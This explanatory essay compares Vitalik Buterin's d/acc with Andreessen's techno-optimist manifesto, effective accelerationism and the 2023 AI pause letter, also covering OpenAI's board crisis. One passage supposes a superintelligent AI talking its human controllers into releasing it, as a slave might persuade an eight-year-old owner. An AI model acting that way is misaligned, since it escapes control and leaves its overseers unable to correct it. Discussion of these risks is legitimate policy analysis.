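# Vitalik Buterin's d/acc as a reply to Andreessen's manifesto, e/acc and the call to pause AI

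## The dispute over AI's speed in late 2023

d/acc is a proposal to speed up technology selectively, favouring whatever defends people and spreads power. The "d" stands for defence, decentralization, democracy and differential, and "acc" is short for acceleration. Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, introduced the term on 27 November 2023, in the middle of a quarrel over how fast artificial intelligence should advance. On one side stood the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had published a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" six weeks earlier, and an online movement by the name of effective accelerationism, or e/acc. On the other stood people who wanted to pause the most powerful AI, or to put it under a single authority. Buterin agreed with part of what each camp believed and joined neither.

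Vitalik Buterin was 29 at the time. Roberts (2023) recalled in *Vitalik is the public intellectual the tech world needs right now* that Buterin had created Ethereum at 19. Ethereum is the second-most-valuable blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep jointly so that users need not trust any one company to keep it. He was therefore an unlikely ally for critics of technology. He also had a stake in the argument, since he works in cryptography and blockchains, which are among the technologies he wants developed faster.

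Two terms recur in the dispute. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task. None existed in 2023, and people disagreed over whether AI companies were heading towards it and what would follow if they built it. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Buterin uses the phrase mainly for extinction. He thinks some islands of civilization would survive a climate disaster, an artificial pandemic or a nuclear war and could rebuild, whereas a hostile superintelligence might leave no survivors. He also fears that humans might live on as the pets of machines, or under a totalitarian state that no one can ever remove. Both outcomes would fit the second part of the definition, though he discusses them separately from existential risk.

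Which camp people join depends largely on how likely they think such an outcome is. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, made this point to Buterin in a 2024 interview. If the chance of disaster is one in 1,000, Wiblin said, the benefits of faster AI far outweigh it. If it is one in two, carrying on would be crazy. Between 1 and 10 per cent, he said, it is "really unclear". Buterin had put his own figure at around 10 per cent in 2023 and had since lowered it to 8 or 9. Someone with an estimate like that does not fit comfortably in either camp, and Buterin's essay places him roughly between the two.

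### The pause letter and the manifesto

The call for a pause came first. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all AI labs to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days earlier. It called for a public and verifiable pause that included all key actors, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange one quickly. The labs were to use the time to write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, that would make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award for computing, Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Elon Musk.

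The letter's demand was narrower than the word "pause" suggests. Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's staff explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that they were not seeking a ban on all AI research or on the use of systems already on the market. The letter ends with the prospect of "a long AI summer". The term "pause advocates" covers the signatories and anyone else who wants development of the most powerful AI halted or slowed until somebody can make it safe. Some of them wanted a pause much longer than six months. When the six months ended in September, no leading lab had paused.

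Effective accelerationists, by contrast, wanted technology, including AI, to progress as fast as possible. Studio Dirt, a culture publication, dates the movement's canonical texts to July 2022 and calls an anonymous Twitter user, Beff Jezos, its most recognizable figure. The account belonged to Guillaume Verdon, a former quantum computing engineer at Google who had founded Extropic, an AI hardware startup. Few people knew this when Buterin wrote his essay, so he refers only to "Beff Jezos". Forbes published Verdon's name on the night of Friday 1 December, according to Pirate Wires' *Thot Police* (2023), an angry column from the next day. That was four days after the essay came out. A week after the Forbes article, the podcast notes for Upstream's *Beff Jezos on doxxing, e/acc, and why crypto will save AI* (2023) described Verdon and another pseudonymous poster, bayeslord, as the movement's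 co-founders. Members call people who hinder progress "decels", and according to Fortune (2023) a favourite target was anyone who wanted to slow AI down for safety reasons.

Andreessen, who co-founded the early web browser company Netscape and later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), gave these ideas a much more prominent platform. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published on 16 October, Andreessen (2023) endorsed "accelerationism" by name. He listed "existential risk" among the slogans of what he called a six-decade campaign against technology, and he described deaths that AI would have prevented had it not been slowed down as "a form of murder". His closing list of "patron saints" includes two anonymous accounts, @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, alongside Adam Smith and Friedrich Nietzsche.

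Press reviews came quickly and were often hostile. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, complained the day after the manifesto appeared that Andreessen had left no room between his own position and the opposite extreme. Meyer argued that risk management and tech ethics need not stand in the way of progress, because they can help a society choose its route. He hoped to read manifestos offering "alternative, less fundamentalist routes to a similar destination", and asked for shorter ones. Buterin's reply fits the first request fairly well but not the second, since at about 10,000 words it is roughly twice as long as Andreessen's manifesto.

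### The week at OpenAI

In November the quarrel seemed to break out inside a company. On Friday the 17th the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The announcement by OpenAI (2023) gave as the reason that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". OpenAI's structure was unusual: a non-profit board governed the whole business, and its independent directors held no shares in it. Four directors removed Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, who was also the company's chief scientist, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. (Buterin's essay has five.)

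The dismissal lasted less than a week. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit and follow Altman to Microsoft, by the count in 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Bloomberg. Late on Tuesday 21 November, the company announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return under a new board (PBS, *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board*, 2023). Metz (2023), in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO*, reported the formal reinstatement on 29 November. Buterin published after the agreement was announced but before Altman was officially back in the job.

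Buterin treats the affair as the debate over the manifesto played out in real life, with people asking whether OpenAI was moving too fast. Many observers agreed, but later evidence makes this reading doubtful. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events and, according to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about the safety of the products, the speed of the work or the company's finances. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024), the reviewers also found that the directors had broad discretion to fire Altman but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

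There are reasons not to treat that as conclusive. The committee that picked WilmerHale consisted of two members of the new board, according to an update to *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board* (Altman and Taylor). Former directors continued to allege that safety concerns had made the dismissal necessary, and their successors were still denying it in May 2024, according to Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024). Two years later Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time of the dismissal, testified under oath in a lawsuit that Musk had brought against the company. She said Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board, and that this was untrue, according to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

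The most plausible reading is that the directors fired Altman over doubts about his honesty, including colleagues' doubts about what he said on safety procedure. Their decision was probably not a vote on how fast to build AI. Buterin could not have known this in November 2023, but the distrust of small boards with large powers that he took from the episode does not depend on the directors' motives.

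### The essay and its three pictures

The essay opens with three versions of an internet meme. In the usual one, as Buterin explained to Wiblin, a boy sits where a road forks. One branch leads to a bright castle under a blue sky and the other to a dark castle in a thunderstorm. Buterin redrew it to show three attitudes to technology:

- In the anti-technology view there is safety behind and dystopia ahead. The bright castle is beside the boy or already behind him, and the one road forward runs into the storm.
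- In the accelerationist view there is danger behind and utopia ahead. The fork has gone, the single road leads to the bright castle, and a bear is chasing the boy, so that dawdling is fatal.
- In Buterin's own view there is danger behind and several paths ahead, some good and some bad. He keeps the bear and puts the fork back.

The bear matters as much as the fork, because without it the traveller could sensibly stop and work out which path to take. The signatories of the March letter proposed roughly that, and none of the three pictures shows their view. They did not think the good times lay behind, and they expected AI to bring a flourishing future if its makers took enough care. The drawing therefore works as a reply to Andreessen and to the nostalgic opponents of technology, but it gives a pause advocate no reason to keep walking beyond the assertion that a bear is there. Buterin has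 to argue against waiting separately, and he does so later in the essay, where much of his worry is about who would have the power to enforce a delay.

In the first long section, Buterin defends technology in terms Andreessen could have endorsed. He shows a chart of life expectancy since 1900, on which the world wars and the Great Leap Forward appear as dips in a steep climb, and concludes that even a decade of delay does enormous harm. He then turns to the environment, which progress damaged, and argues that people deliberately repaired the ozone layer and cleaned the air. In the next section, he treats AI as an exception to this good news. Most inventions are tools, but he thinks AI may be "a new type of mind", with a serious chance of overtaking humans as the planet's leading species. He also discusses the three fears here, which are extinction, humans becoming pets, and permanent tyranny.

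Buterin introduces d/acc only at this point. He proposes applying it to physical infrastructure, biology, computer security, and sorting true claims from false ones. He also includes tools for making decisions in large groups, though he admits that some of these stretch the word "defence". He then concedes that d/acc "does not yet address the big elephant in the room", meaning superintelligence. In a separate section on that subject, he finds fault with both a single global AI project and a balance among many rival AIs, and leans towards a gradual merger of humans with their machines. He closes by telling followers of various philosophies, including e/acc, how d/acc fits with what they already believe, and by professing his faith in humanity.

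Because of this layout, a reader can accept d/acc and reject the merger, or the reverse. Buterin expects d/acc to apply well even if the fears about AI prove largely unfounded. People who praised the essay may therefore have been praising different proposals.

### Reviewers and first readers

Buterin got feedback on his essay from people in both camps before he published it. He thanks Sriram Krishnan, then a general partner at Andreessen's firm, a16z. He also thanks two people who had signed the pause letter. Jaan Tallinn co-founded Skype and the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter. Nate Soares signed as executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had been warning about superintelligence for many years. The acknowledgments do not mean that the three endorsed the essay, and Buterin does not record what any of them objected to.

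Both sides received Buterin's essay unusually warmly. Wiblin told him he believed it was the only thing ever to get an approving retweet from both Andreessen and AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes, an account that posts warnings of AI doom. Buterin explained that he had taken seriously both the fear that AI might kill everyone and the fear that the solution might be a totalitarian world government. That explanation seems right but incomplete, because a retweet takes little effort and the two retweeters may well have approved of different parts of the essay.

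In the press, Roberts attributed much of the essay's appeal to its tone, writing on 1 December that Buterin, unlike Andreessen, had no contempt for people who disagreed with him. A writer for the crypto outlet Unchained was less enthusiastic, finding the essay broad and subtle but also a rebranding of the left-wing libertarianism that the Ethereum community already held.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, a forum where much of the argument about AI risk takes place, posted Buterin's essay there on 28 November. He wrote that he resonated with a lot of it but had "conflicting feelings" about trying to create movements and ideologies of this sort. One reader asked how anybody could unite behind 10,000 words of a single person's beliefs, and invited others to sum up d/acc in a paragraph without looking at anyone else's summary. Another objected to the essay's historical comparisons, pointing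 out that people had lived with smog and the ozone hole for years before fixing them, whereas a superintelligence that went wrong might leave no one alive to fix it.

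## What Buterin accepted and rejected in Andreessen's manifesto

### From growth to "a form of murder"

Andreessen bases his manifesto on economic growth. He writes that growth can come from more people, more natural resources or better technology, but that only technology can sustain it, because developed countries are losing population and natural resources are sharply limited. He also believes that "everything good is downstream of growth", so on his account slowing technology holds back almost everything good.

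Andreessen relies on markets to direct technology. He calls the two together the "techno-capital machine", a phrase he borrows from the philosopher Nick Land, and describes a loop in which trade and invention lower prices, people spend the money they save on other things, and entrepreneurs think up new things to sell them. He thinks the loop can continue indefinitely because human wants are endless. He also thinks no planner could replace markets, following the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that the people nearest the buyer have the knowledge that matters and central planners have almost none of it.

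From there, Andreessen claims that more technology can solve any material problem, including those technology has caused. As evidence, he cites the Green Revolution for hunger, electric light for darkness and vaccines for pandemics. He describes AI as a "universal problem solver" that could prevent deaths from car crashes, disease and friendly fire in war. In his line about murder, he reasons that whoever delays AI shares the blame for the deaths it would have prevented.

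Andreessen counts only the deaths that slowing AI would cause. If fast AI could also kill people, then by the same logic hurrying might be a form of murder too, and one would have to compare the two risks. Andreessen makes no such comparison in the manifesto. He lists "existential risk" among enemy ideas, along with the Precautionary Principle, the idea that a technology should be held back until there is good evidence that it is safe. He blames that principle for stopping civilian nuclear power and says it would have blocked nearly all progress since fire. Earlier in 2023, he had argued in an essay and then in the podcast conversation *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023) that fears of an AI catastrophe are misplaced. By October he was treating the question as settled, and a reader who thinks it is still open has little reason to accept the charge of murder.

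### The cost of delay

Buterin agrees with much of Andreessen's case for technology. He cites rising life expectancy, falling poverty, cheaper goods and the spread of the internet to most of the world. He writes that if biotechnology advances as far in the next 75 years as computers did in the last 75, the results may exceed almost anyone's expectations. A ten-year delay in such a field would lead to a great many deaths. Andreessen makes the same argument about delaying AI, but he calls the resulting deaths a form of murder.

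Buterin comes even closer to Andreessen on medicine. He thinks the FDA, the American drug regulator, is far too ready to delay or block new drugs. He complains that bioethicists too often treat 20 deaths in a failed experiment as a tragedy and 200,000 deaths from a delayed treatment as a statistic. He is uneasy about slowing even one sector, because the sectors depend on one another.

Buterin also distrusts arguments against growth because of their history. The "limits to growth" thesis of the 1970s held that growing population and industry would use up the Earth's resources, and Buterin says it helped inspire China's one-child policy and mass forced sterilizations in India. Like Andreessen, he rejects stagnation, and he does not want to keep the world roughly as it is "but with less greed and more public healthcare".

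Andreessen and Buterin also both dislike concentrated economic power. Andreessen's list of enemies includes central planning, monopolies and cartels, and Buterin could agree with that part of it. But Andreessen thinks markets prevent monopolies. After years of trying to stop any one group from dominating Ethereum, Buterin concluded that many markets drift towards monopoly unless people deliberately work against it.

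### Who chooses the direction

Buterin's first objection to the manifesto comes from the same disagreement on a larger scale. He thinks the direction of technology matters as well as its speed, and that following the formula "maximize profit" will not by itself lead in the right direction. As evidence, he points to climate change, the big exception to a century of improvement, and cites studies suggesting that it could cause a hundred million excess deaths by 2100. He is still hopeful, because people have dealt with environmental damage before.

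Buterin's best example is the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying it, and the layer has been recovering for decades. Nobody could sell an intact ozone layer, so no rising price gave entrepreneurs a reason to protect it. The example also counts against the idea that the answer to a material problem is always more technology. Michael Nielsen, a researcher, makes a related point in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), a long commentary published two days after the essay. He lists the ozone-destroying chemicals with asbestos and DDT as things people gave up, and argues that progress sometimes consists of giving up a technology.

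Air pollution is weaker evidence. Buterin cites the Great Smog of London in 1952 and says the air has improved since then because people acted to clean it. He says he saw the end of a similar change in China, where heavy smog was normal in 2014 but the air often seemed as clean as in many Western cities by 2020. But he notes that London's air was even worse in the late 19th century. If so, it had been getting cleaner for decades before the Great Smog, and a follower of Andreessen could credit some of that to better fuels and richer households.

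Solar power is an intermediate case. Buterin says that decades of concern about the climate led engineers to work on solar panels and led companies and governments to fund the research. Andreessen's "techno-capital machine" did some of this work, but concern about the climate helped direct it.

Andreessen also argues that technologically advanced societies improve nature and stagnant ones ruin it, and he tells doubters to look up the Aral Sea, which the Soviet Union largely destroyed. This is a fair argument against Soviet planning, but it does not show that markets repair environmental damage on their own, because capitalist countries also passed laws and signed treaties. Buterin needs to show only that somebody had to decide to fix the damage, and the ozone layer alone is enough to support that.

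Andreessen defends profit mainly by citing the economist William Nordhaus's figure that creators of a technology keep about 2% of the economic value it produces, while the other 98% goes to the rest of society. Andreessen concludes that innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic".

Even if the figure is exactly right, it measures who gains from what companies build, not whether they build the right things. A small share for the inventor can make those choices worse. Suppose two inventions each cost $10 million to develop. One is worth $1 billion to the world, and its maker can keep 2% of that, or $20 million. The other is worth $5 billion but is hard to charge for, so its maker can keep only 0.1%, or $5 million. An investor looking for profit funds the first and turns down the second, which would have done five times as much good. The figure also leaves out harm to people who never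 bought the product.

Nielsen uses the Covid vaccines as a real example. He writes that their makers captured almost none of the value they created, and that in the long run the world would be better off if they had made ten times the profit. Andreessen returned to this line of argument in The a16z Show's *Marc Andreessen on Evaluating Founders and AI's Consumer Surplus* (2026), where he discussed the value that users get from AI beyond what they pay for it.

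Buterin says little about what could guide choices better than profit. He tells libertarian readers that d/acc accepts some government intervention now, at least where changing the culture does not work, to prevent a much worse loss of freedom later. His own evidence supports a stronger position, since protecting the ozone layer took a binding treaty. Nielsen presses him on exactly how the market should change. Safety and security are often public goods, which people benefit from whether or not they pay, so companies supply too little of them. Nielsen mentions a carbon price as a model and, in a footnote, wonders about a tax on AI to address the harms it does.

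Buterin urges developers to build profitable things that also help humanity thrive. This is good advice when safety is profitable, though investors might have worked that out without him. Otherwise, he is asking people to give up money, and Nielsen doubts that an appeal to values will be enough. Buterin's own biomedical funds came from a cryptocurrency windfall in 2021, which others cannot copy. He has good grounds for saying that profit alone did not fix the ozone layer, but he does not say what would make companies choose better in future.

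### A new kind of mind

Buterin's second objection is that AI is unlike earlier inventions. Optimists often argue that fears of AI are exaggerated because fears of earlier inventions were, and Buterin agrees that the pessimists were wrong, on balance, about everything from the wheel to the telephone. But he would sooner group AI with humans surpassing monkeys, multicellular life surpassing single-celled life, the origin of life, and perhaps the Industrial Revolution. If that grouping is right, the long record of useful inventions is very weak evidence about AI. There are only a handful of relevant precedents, and in one of them humans displaced monkeys as the dominant animals.

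Andreessen also thinks AI is a major technology. He writes that engineers are "literally making sand think", and he expects an "intelligence takeoff". Yet he believes that humans will always be the masters of technology, and he gives no argument for this. The claim comes in a passage about courage, where he condemns "victim mentality" and calls humans the apex predator.

Buterin uses fiction to show what losing that position might be like. He asked people to name a future with superintelligent AI that they would want to live in, and by far the most common answer was the Culture, the setting of a series of novels by Iain Banks. Its humans live in comfort, usually for about 400 years, alongside very capable AIs called Minds. Buterin objects that the Minds run everything. Even the humans who seem to be heroes are usually carrying out a Mind's plan. He concludes that it is very hard to imagine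 a friendly world under superintelligent AI in which humans are "anything other than pets".

Buterin does not think an arrangement like the one in *Star Trek*, where human crews give orders to their computers, could last. A human commander would know less than the machine and think less well, so where there is any competition, societies that let the machines decide would outperform those that insisted on human control. The machine might also persuade humans to free it. Buterin asks the reader to imagine being the legal slave of an eight-year-old, with plenty of time to talk to the child. His strong instinct is that the slave could persuade the child to sign a release.

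This argument is a stronger challenge to Andreessen's position than a warning about extinction, because it applies even if everything he promises comes true and everyone survives and is rich. He also shares the value behind it. He opposes a universal basic income because he says it would turn people into "zoo animals", and he says humans are meant to be useful. Elsewhere in the manifesto he concedes that machines already make decisions for us, but says material abundance more than makes up for it.

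Andreessen argues that people will remain useful because of comparative advantage, the economic principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by leaving some tasks to others. He thinks it guarantees high employment at any level of technology. Even if he is right, people could have jobs without being in charge, like the many humans in Banks's novels who work for the Minds.

Buterin's reasoning also has gaps. Nielsen points out that humans still hold the world chess championship, although chess is fiercely competitive and computers play it vastly better. The example is narrow, because organizers keep computers out of the championship and no organizer has that kind of authority over rival companies or armies. Still, chess suggests that people can reserve an activity for themselves when they care enough about it, so Buterin may be too quick to treat the outcome as nearly inescapable.

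Nielsen also doubts that control is something people now have and might suddenly lose. He argues that large organizations already shape most lives, and that anyone who justifies building superintelligence by asking "what if China did it first?" has already given up a lot of agency. Novels are weak evidence, since a story can be convincing and false, but the Culture does show that the future Buterin's respondents liked best has a flaw many of them may not have noticed.

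### When version N leaves no survivors

Buterin sums up his environmental examples by writing that version N of our technology often causes a problem and version N+1 fixes it, if people make the effort. The LessWrong commenter who objected to his historical comparisons was disputing this claim, since nobody will be left to build version N+1 if version N can wipe out humanity quickly.

Buterin already concedes most of the commenter's point, so it does not show that he contradicts himself. He draws his lesson from pollution before he gets to AI, and then says that AI is fundamentally different and calls for unusual care.

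The objection does limit what the examples can prove. They count against Andreessen's faith in markets, but they give no reason to expect that people could repair a superintelligence after it went wrong. The life-expectancy chart gives no such reason either, because people could only have drawn it if humanity had survived its earlier mistakes. Buterin wants protective technologies to move faster, so that at least some protection is ready before the danger arrives, but he does not conclude that AI developers should simply stop.

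Nielsen extends the worry beyond AI and calls this his one major overall concern about d/acc. He thinks people have usually coped with dangerous technology because worse threats prompted stronger responses. That would fail against "recipes for ruin", his term for inventions that could destroy civilization and would be trivially easy to make once somebody knew how, so that ignorance would be the only protection. No one knows whether such recipes exist. If they do, Buterin cannot treat superintelligence as the single exception to an otherwise reassuring history, because another might come from biology. In that case, Nielsen says, d/acc is a good start but does not address the central long-run problem.

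### Andreessen's firm in 2026

Andreessen Horowitz continued to oppose a slowdown. In *The State of American AI Policy* (Casado, Midha and Torenberg, 2025), partners at the firm welcomed Washington's move from "pause AI" to winning an AI race. On 1 January 2026 the firm re-aired *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023), a conversation about the manifesto, and the talk about AI saving the world came out again four days later.

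*Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz, Diamandis and colleagues, 2026), a February episode of the podcast Moonshots, covers whether anyone can or should pause AI. Horowitz, who co-founded Andreessen's firm with him, recalled telling a Biden administration official that regulating AI means regulating mathematics. Notes on the episode quote him as seeing "real danger" in an attempted pause, because whoever builds AI has a lot of control over how society works. Buterin fears that whoever enforced a pause would have similar control.

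In a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), released in April, Andreessen argued that AI utopians and doomers are both too optimistic about the pace of change, given the messy reality of eight billion people. If people adopt AI slowly whatever the laboratories do, a short delay in the laboratories may cause fewer deaths than he implied in 2023, when he called deaths from holding AI back a form of murder. But slow adoption also gives him a reason to worry less about disaster, so it need not make him any friendlier to a pause. His firm has not become friendlier to one either. Its page for *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), a debate it hosted between Buterin and Verdon, also lists an episode called "The Case Against an AI Pause", with Eddy Lazzarin, who hosted the debate, and Theo Jaffee.

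By September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the leading AI company that makes Claude, was also asking for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls for slower gains in what AI models can do, so that work on their risks can keep up. Amodei feels the harm of delay as keenly as Andreessen does, since his father died of a disease a few years before a cure arrived. He wants to slow down anyway, and expects progress would still seem fast.

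Dave Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf, who had criticized Andreessen's manifesto in 2023, was less impressed. He observed that Amodei's company was winning the race, and he does not want the industry to regulate itself. He argues that any emerging technology "bends toward money", and that regulation can change which uses of it make money. This partly answers the question Nielsen put to Buterin, though Karpf would let the people who build the technology choose much less.

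## How d/acc differs from effective accelerationism

### An argument from thermodynamics

Effective accelerationism started as talk among anonymous Twitter users. Beff Jezos announced it there in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, and several people replied asking what e/acc was. Ten months later he described its origins in a live Twitter conversation, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). He said that he and a few others, including bayeslord, used to meet online to discuss the meaning of life. They bonded over mocking AI safety and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and takes AI risk seriously.

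E/acc's founders, Beff Jezos and bayeslord, set out its doctrine in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (10 July 2022). They start from the physics of living things, which take in free energy (energy that can do work) and turn it into entropy (roughly, disorder). Citing the physicist Jeremy England, they claim that matter tends to rearrange itself into forms that do this better, and that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which it has done so. On this view, evolution is a special case, because things that copy themselves use up more energy. Intelligence is a faster version of the same process, because a creature that notices patterns finds resources sooner. They describe companies and states as "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and capitalism as a form of intelligence that moves resources to the most useful of them. E/acc aims to help this process along, following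 what they call the "will of the universe".

They also argue that nobody could control the process well, because planners use simple models of a chaotic system, information gets lost on its way up a hierarchy, and corruption at the top harms everything below. The founders also cite a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher. In their version, a population's average fitness rises in proportion to how much fitness varies within it. They argue that regulation slows adaptation because it reduces variety.

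The physics that e/acc's proponents cite is real, but it isn't enough to support their argument. They trace the word "exponentially" to a theorem that compares a process with its reversal. If a process produces entropy S, measured in units of Boltzmann's constant, it is e^S times as likely to run forwards as backwards. For ten units, that is about 22,000 times. This helps explain why broken eggs do not reassemble themselves. It does not by itself show that a civilization is more likely to exist if it burns more energy, because the odds also depend on how easily matter can reach each state.

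Even if the universe favoured such futures, that would not give people a reason to want them. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum made this objection in answer to *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, and complained that accelerationists reply that anyone who fights the universe will lose. That reply undercuts the movement, because nobody needs to accelerate an inevitable outcome, and if people can change the outcome, they have to decide whether it is good. A reader of the founders' newsletter imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants her nutrients back.

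In Fisher's theorem, variety raises average fitness because the unfit die out and the others survive. That works for companies, which can go bankrupt one at a time, but it is no reason to think an experiment that could destroy the whole population is safe.

E/acc's founders differ from Buterin most sharply over who should inherit the future. They write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence and life. Beff Jezos calls himself a post-humanist, and the notes compare attachment to the human form with the old belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. They do not wish for human extinction. A commenter under the LessWrong post *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* called that accusation a smear, since Jezos thinks a world with less consciousness would be worth less. The same commenter thought the main disagreement was over whether markets keep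 technology aligned with what people value. That seems right, and it is close to the question on which Buterin disagreed with Andreessen.

### A subspecies of e/acc?

Buterin describes e/acc as an appreciation of the massive benefits of technology and a desire to bring them sooner, and he sympathizes with it "in a lot of contexts". He criticizes the American drug regulator and mentions delays in approving Covid tests, Covid vaccines and malaria vaccines. In such cases he wants officials to move faster, as an accelerationist would.

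Buterin is uneasy about e/acc's enthusiasm for military technology. He points out that anyone who supports military technology in general has to believe that the dominant power will reliably be on the right side, now and in the future. American weapons were easy to see as a force for good in 2023, when they were helping Ukraine defend itself, but general support requires trusting that this will continue. He asks whether being an e/acc means being "an America maximalist", betting everything on the government's morals and the country's success.

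The 2022 notes do not require that bet. The founders distrust central authority, and in an aside they hope for an archipelago of small states competing for members and capital. Andreessen does make the bet in his manifesto, since he calls a technologically strong America a force for good, so Buterin's question is fairer to him than to the founders. Still, competition among small states would not make weapons harmless, and the notes contain no other answer to Buterin's question.

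Buterin tells accelerationists that d/acc is "a subspecies of e/acc", only more selective and intentional. This description is diplomatic, and it fits e/acc as he summarizes it. But it is hard to reconcile with the e/acc notes, which argue that people cannot select a direction well from above. Someone who believes that capitalism is already the intelligence in charge will see being "more selective" as more than a small amendment.

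The two philosophies partly agree about biology, though. Buterin's hopes for merging with machines extend to uploading human minds to computers, which would also leave biology behind. He wants to preserve human agency, and he is willing to change a great deal else to keep it.

### Mountains, steppes and castles

Buterin chooses between technologies first by their offence-defence balance, meaning how easy they make it to attack others compared with protecting oneself. He uses "attack" broadly, to mean acting against other people's interests in ways they feel they must react to. When defence is easy, fewer people die and less wealth is destroyed. He thinks it also matters that free government survives more easily, though this benefit is less obvious.

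Buterin's main example is Switzerland. Its cantons have a lot of power, its citizens settle major questions by referendum, and many of them do not know who the president is. The Alps protect a country that might otherwise be easy to conquer. He makes the same point about Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia where, as the anthropologist James C. Scott described, people lived for centuries without a state. He contrasts these places with the open Eurasian steppes. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that island powers tend to value freedom and trade, whereas people on the steppe had to conquer or be conquered.

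The mechanism is plausible, because people who can protect themselves have less need of a strong ruler. But the historical evidence is thin, because Buterin picks places that fit his argument. Afghanistan has formidable mountains and has rarely had liberal government, so mountains may help a free society last without doing much to create one.

Medieval castles are a more awkward case because they were excellent defences, but lords also used them to rule everyone nearby. In his January 2025 sequel to the essay, Buterin addresses this by contrasting the Swiss and Zomian kind of defence with the kind that lords and castles provided (Buterin 2025, cited here in translation as *Vitalik's new article*). It therefore matters who can use a defence, because a castle protects whoever controls it, unlike mountains, which protect everyone who lives among them.

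The idea of speeding up protective technologies and holding back dangerous ones, known as differential technology development, is older than d/acc. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a version in 2002, and Buterin credits the idea to effective altruist literature, citing a 2022 explanation by Oxford researchers. Buterin calls d/acc a "subspecies of e/acc", but its central idea comes from effective altruists, whom e/acc's founders had bonded over mocking. Nielsen describes Buterin's essay as an account of what it would mean to take differential technology development seriously. He likes that Buterin, unlike e/acc, does not try to explain everything with one principle, but he wonders how much creativity a society gives up when it puts defence first.

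### Four kinds of defence

Buterin divides defensive technology into atoms and bits. He then divides atoms into large physical things and biology, and bits by whether reasonable people would easily agree on who the attacker is. He uses "cyber defence" for protection against attacks where they would agree, such as emptying a stranger's digital wallet, and "info defence" for cases where they might not, such as a misleading claim about a war.

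For physical defence, Buterin thinks resilient infrastructure is more underrated than missile shields, because broken supply chains would probably kill more people in a nuclear war than the blasts and initial radiation. He gives the example of Starlink, the satellite internet service that kept Ukraine connected. In biology, he imagines a system that could detect an outbreak and get vaccines to people around the world within a month, some as nose sprays they could give themselves. Governments would then have less reason to impose mandates.

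Buterin's example of cyber defence is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A voter could use one with a digital passport to prove that she is a citizen and has not already voted, without revealing who she is. For info defence, he likes Community Notes, Twitter's system for adding corrections to posts. Its algorithm favours notes that users across the political spectrum approve of, not simply the most popular ones.

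These examples are defensive, but some are more decentralized than others. A zero-knowledge proof protects its user without giving anyone else power over her. Starlink also protects its users, but one company runs it and can decide where it works.

### An AI that finds software flaws

Buterin admits that some technologies are hard to classify. He counts nuclear weapons as favouring offence and nuclear power as neutral, and says a technology may play different roles over different periods. He compares "defence" with "freedom", a word people find useful although they disagree about exactly what it covers.

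AI that finds flaws in software is a harder test than either, and Buterin does not work through it in his essay. An attacker and a defender can give the same program to the same model and get the same list of flaws. The attacker then needs only one flaw that works, while the defender has to fix nearly all of them, check that the repairs break nothing else, and persuade users to install them. If both sides find the same 100 flaws and the defender repairs 95, the attacker still has five to choose from.

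Repairs can easily fall behind, because a model may list flaws faster than the people who maintain the software can fix them and test the fixes. Reporting flaws privately to maintainers does not reveal them to attackers, but an attacker with a similar model could find many of the same flaws independently.

A model that finds software flaws probably favours offence while repairs lag and defence later on, because a program has a limited number of flaws and each repair removes one. The balance then depends on how fast people can write and install repairs, which is not a property of the model. Someone applying d/acc here should fund repairs before funding the search for more flaws. Buterin's distinction does lead to this useful guidance, but only once one stops asking whether the model itself is defensive.

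Maintainers would benefit from getting a model early, but a company can give them a head start only by withholding the model from everyone else for a while. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a related case. In early December, the American government and eight large technology companies urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Mowshowitz warned that AI will break things nobody expected and that some of the consequences could be terrifying, especially if American firms' closed models did not have a large lead. If he is right, defence sometimes needs the concentration of power that the other half of d/acc opposes.

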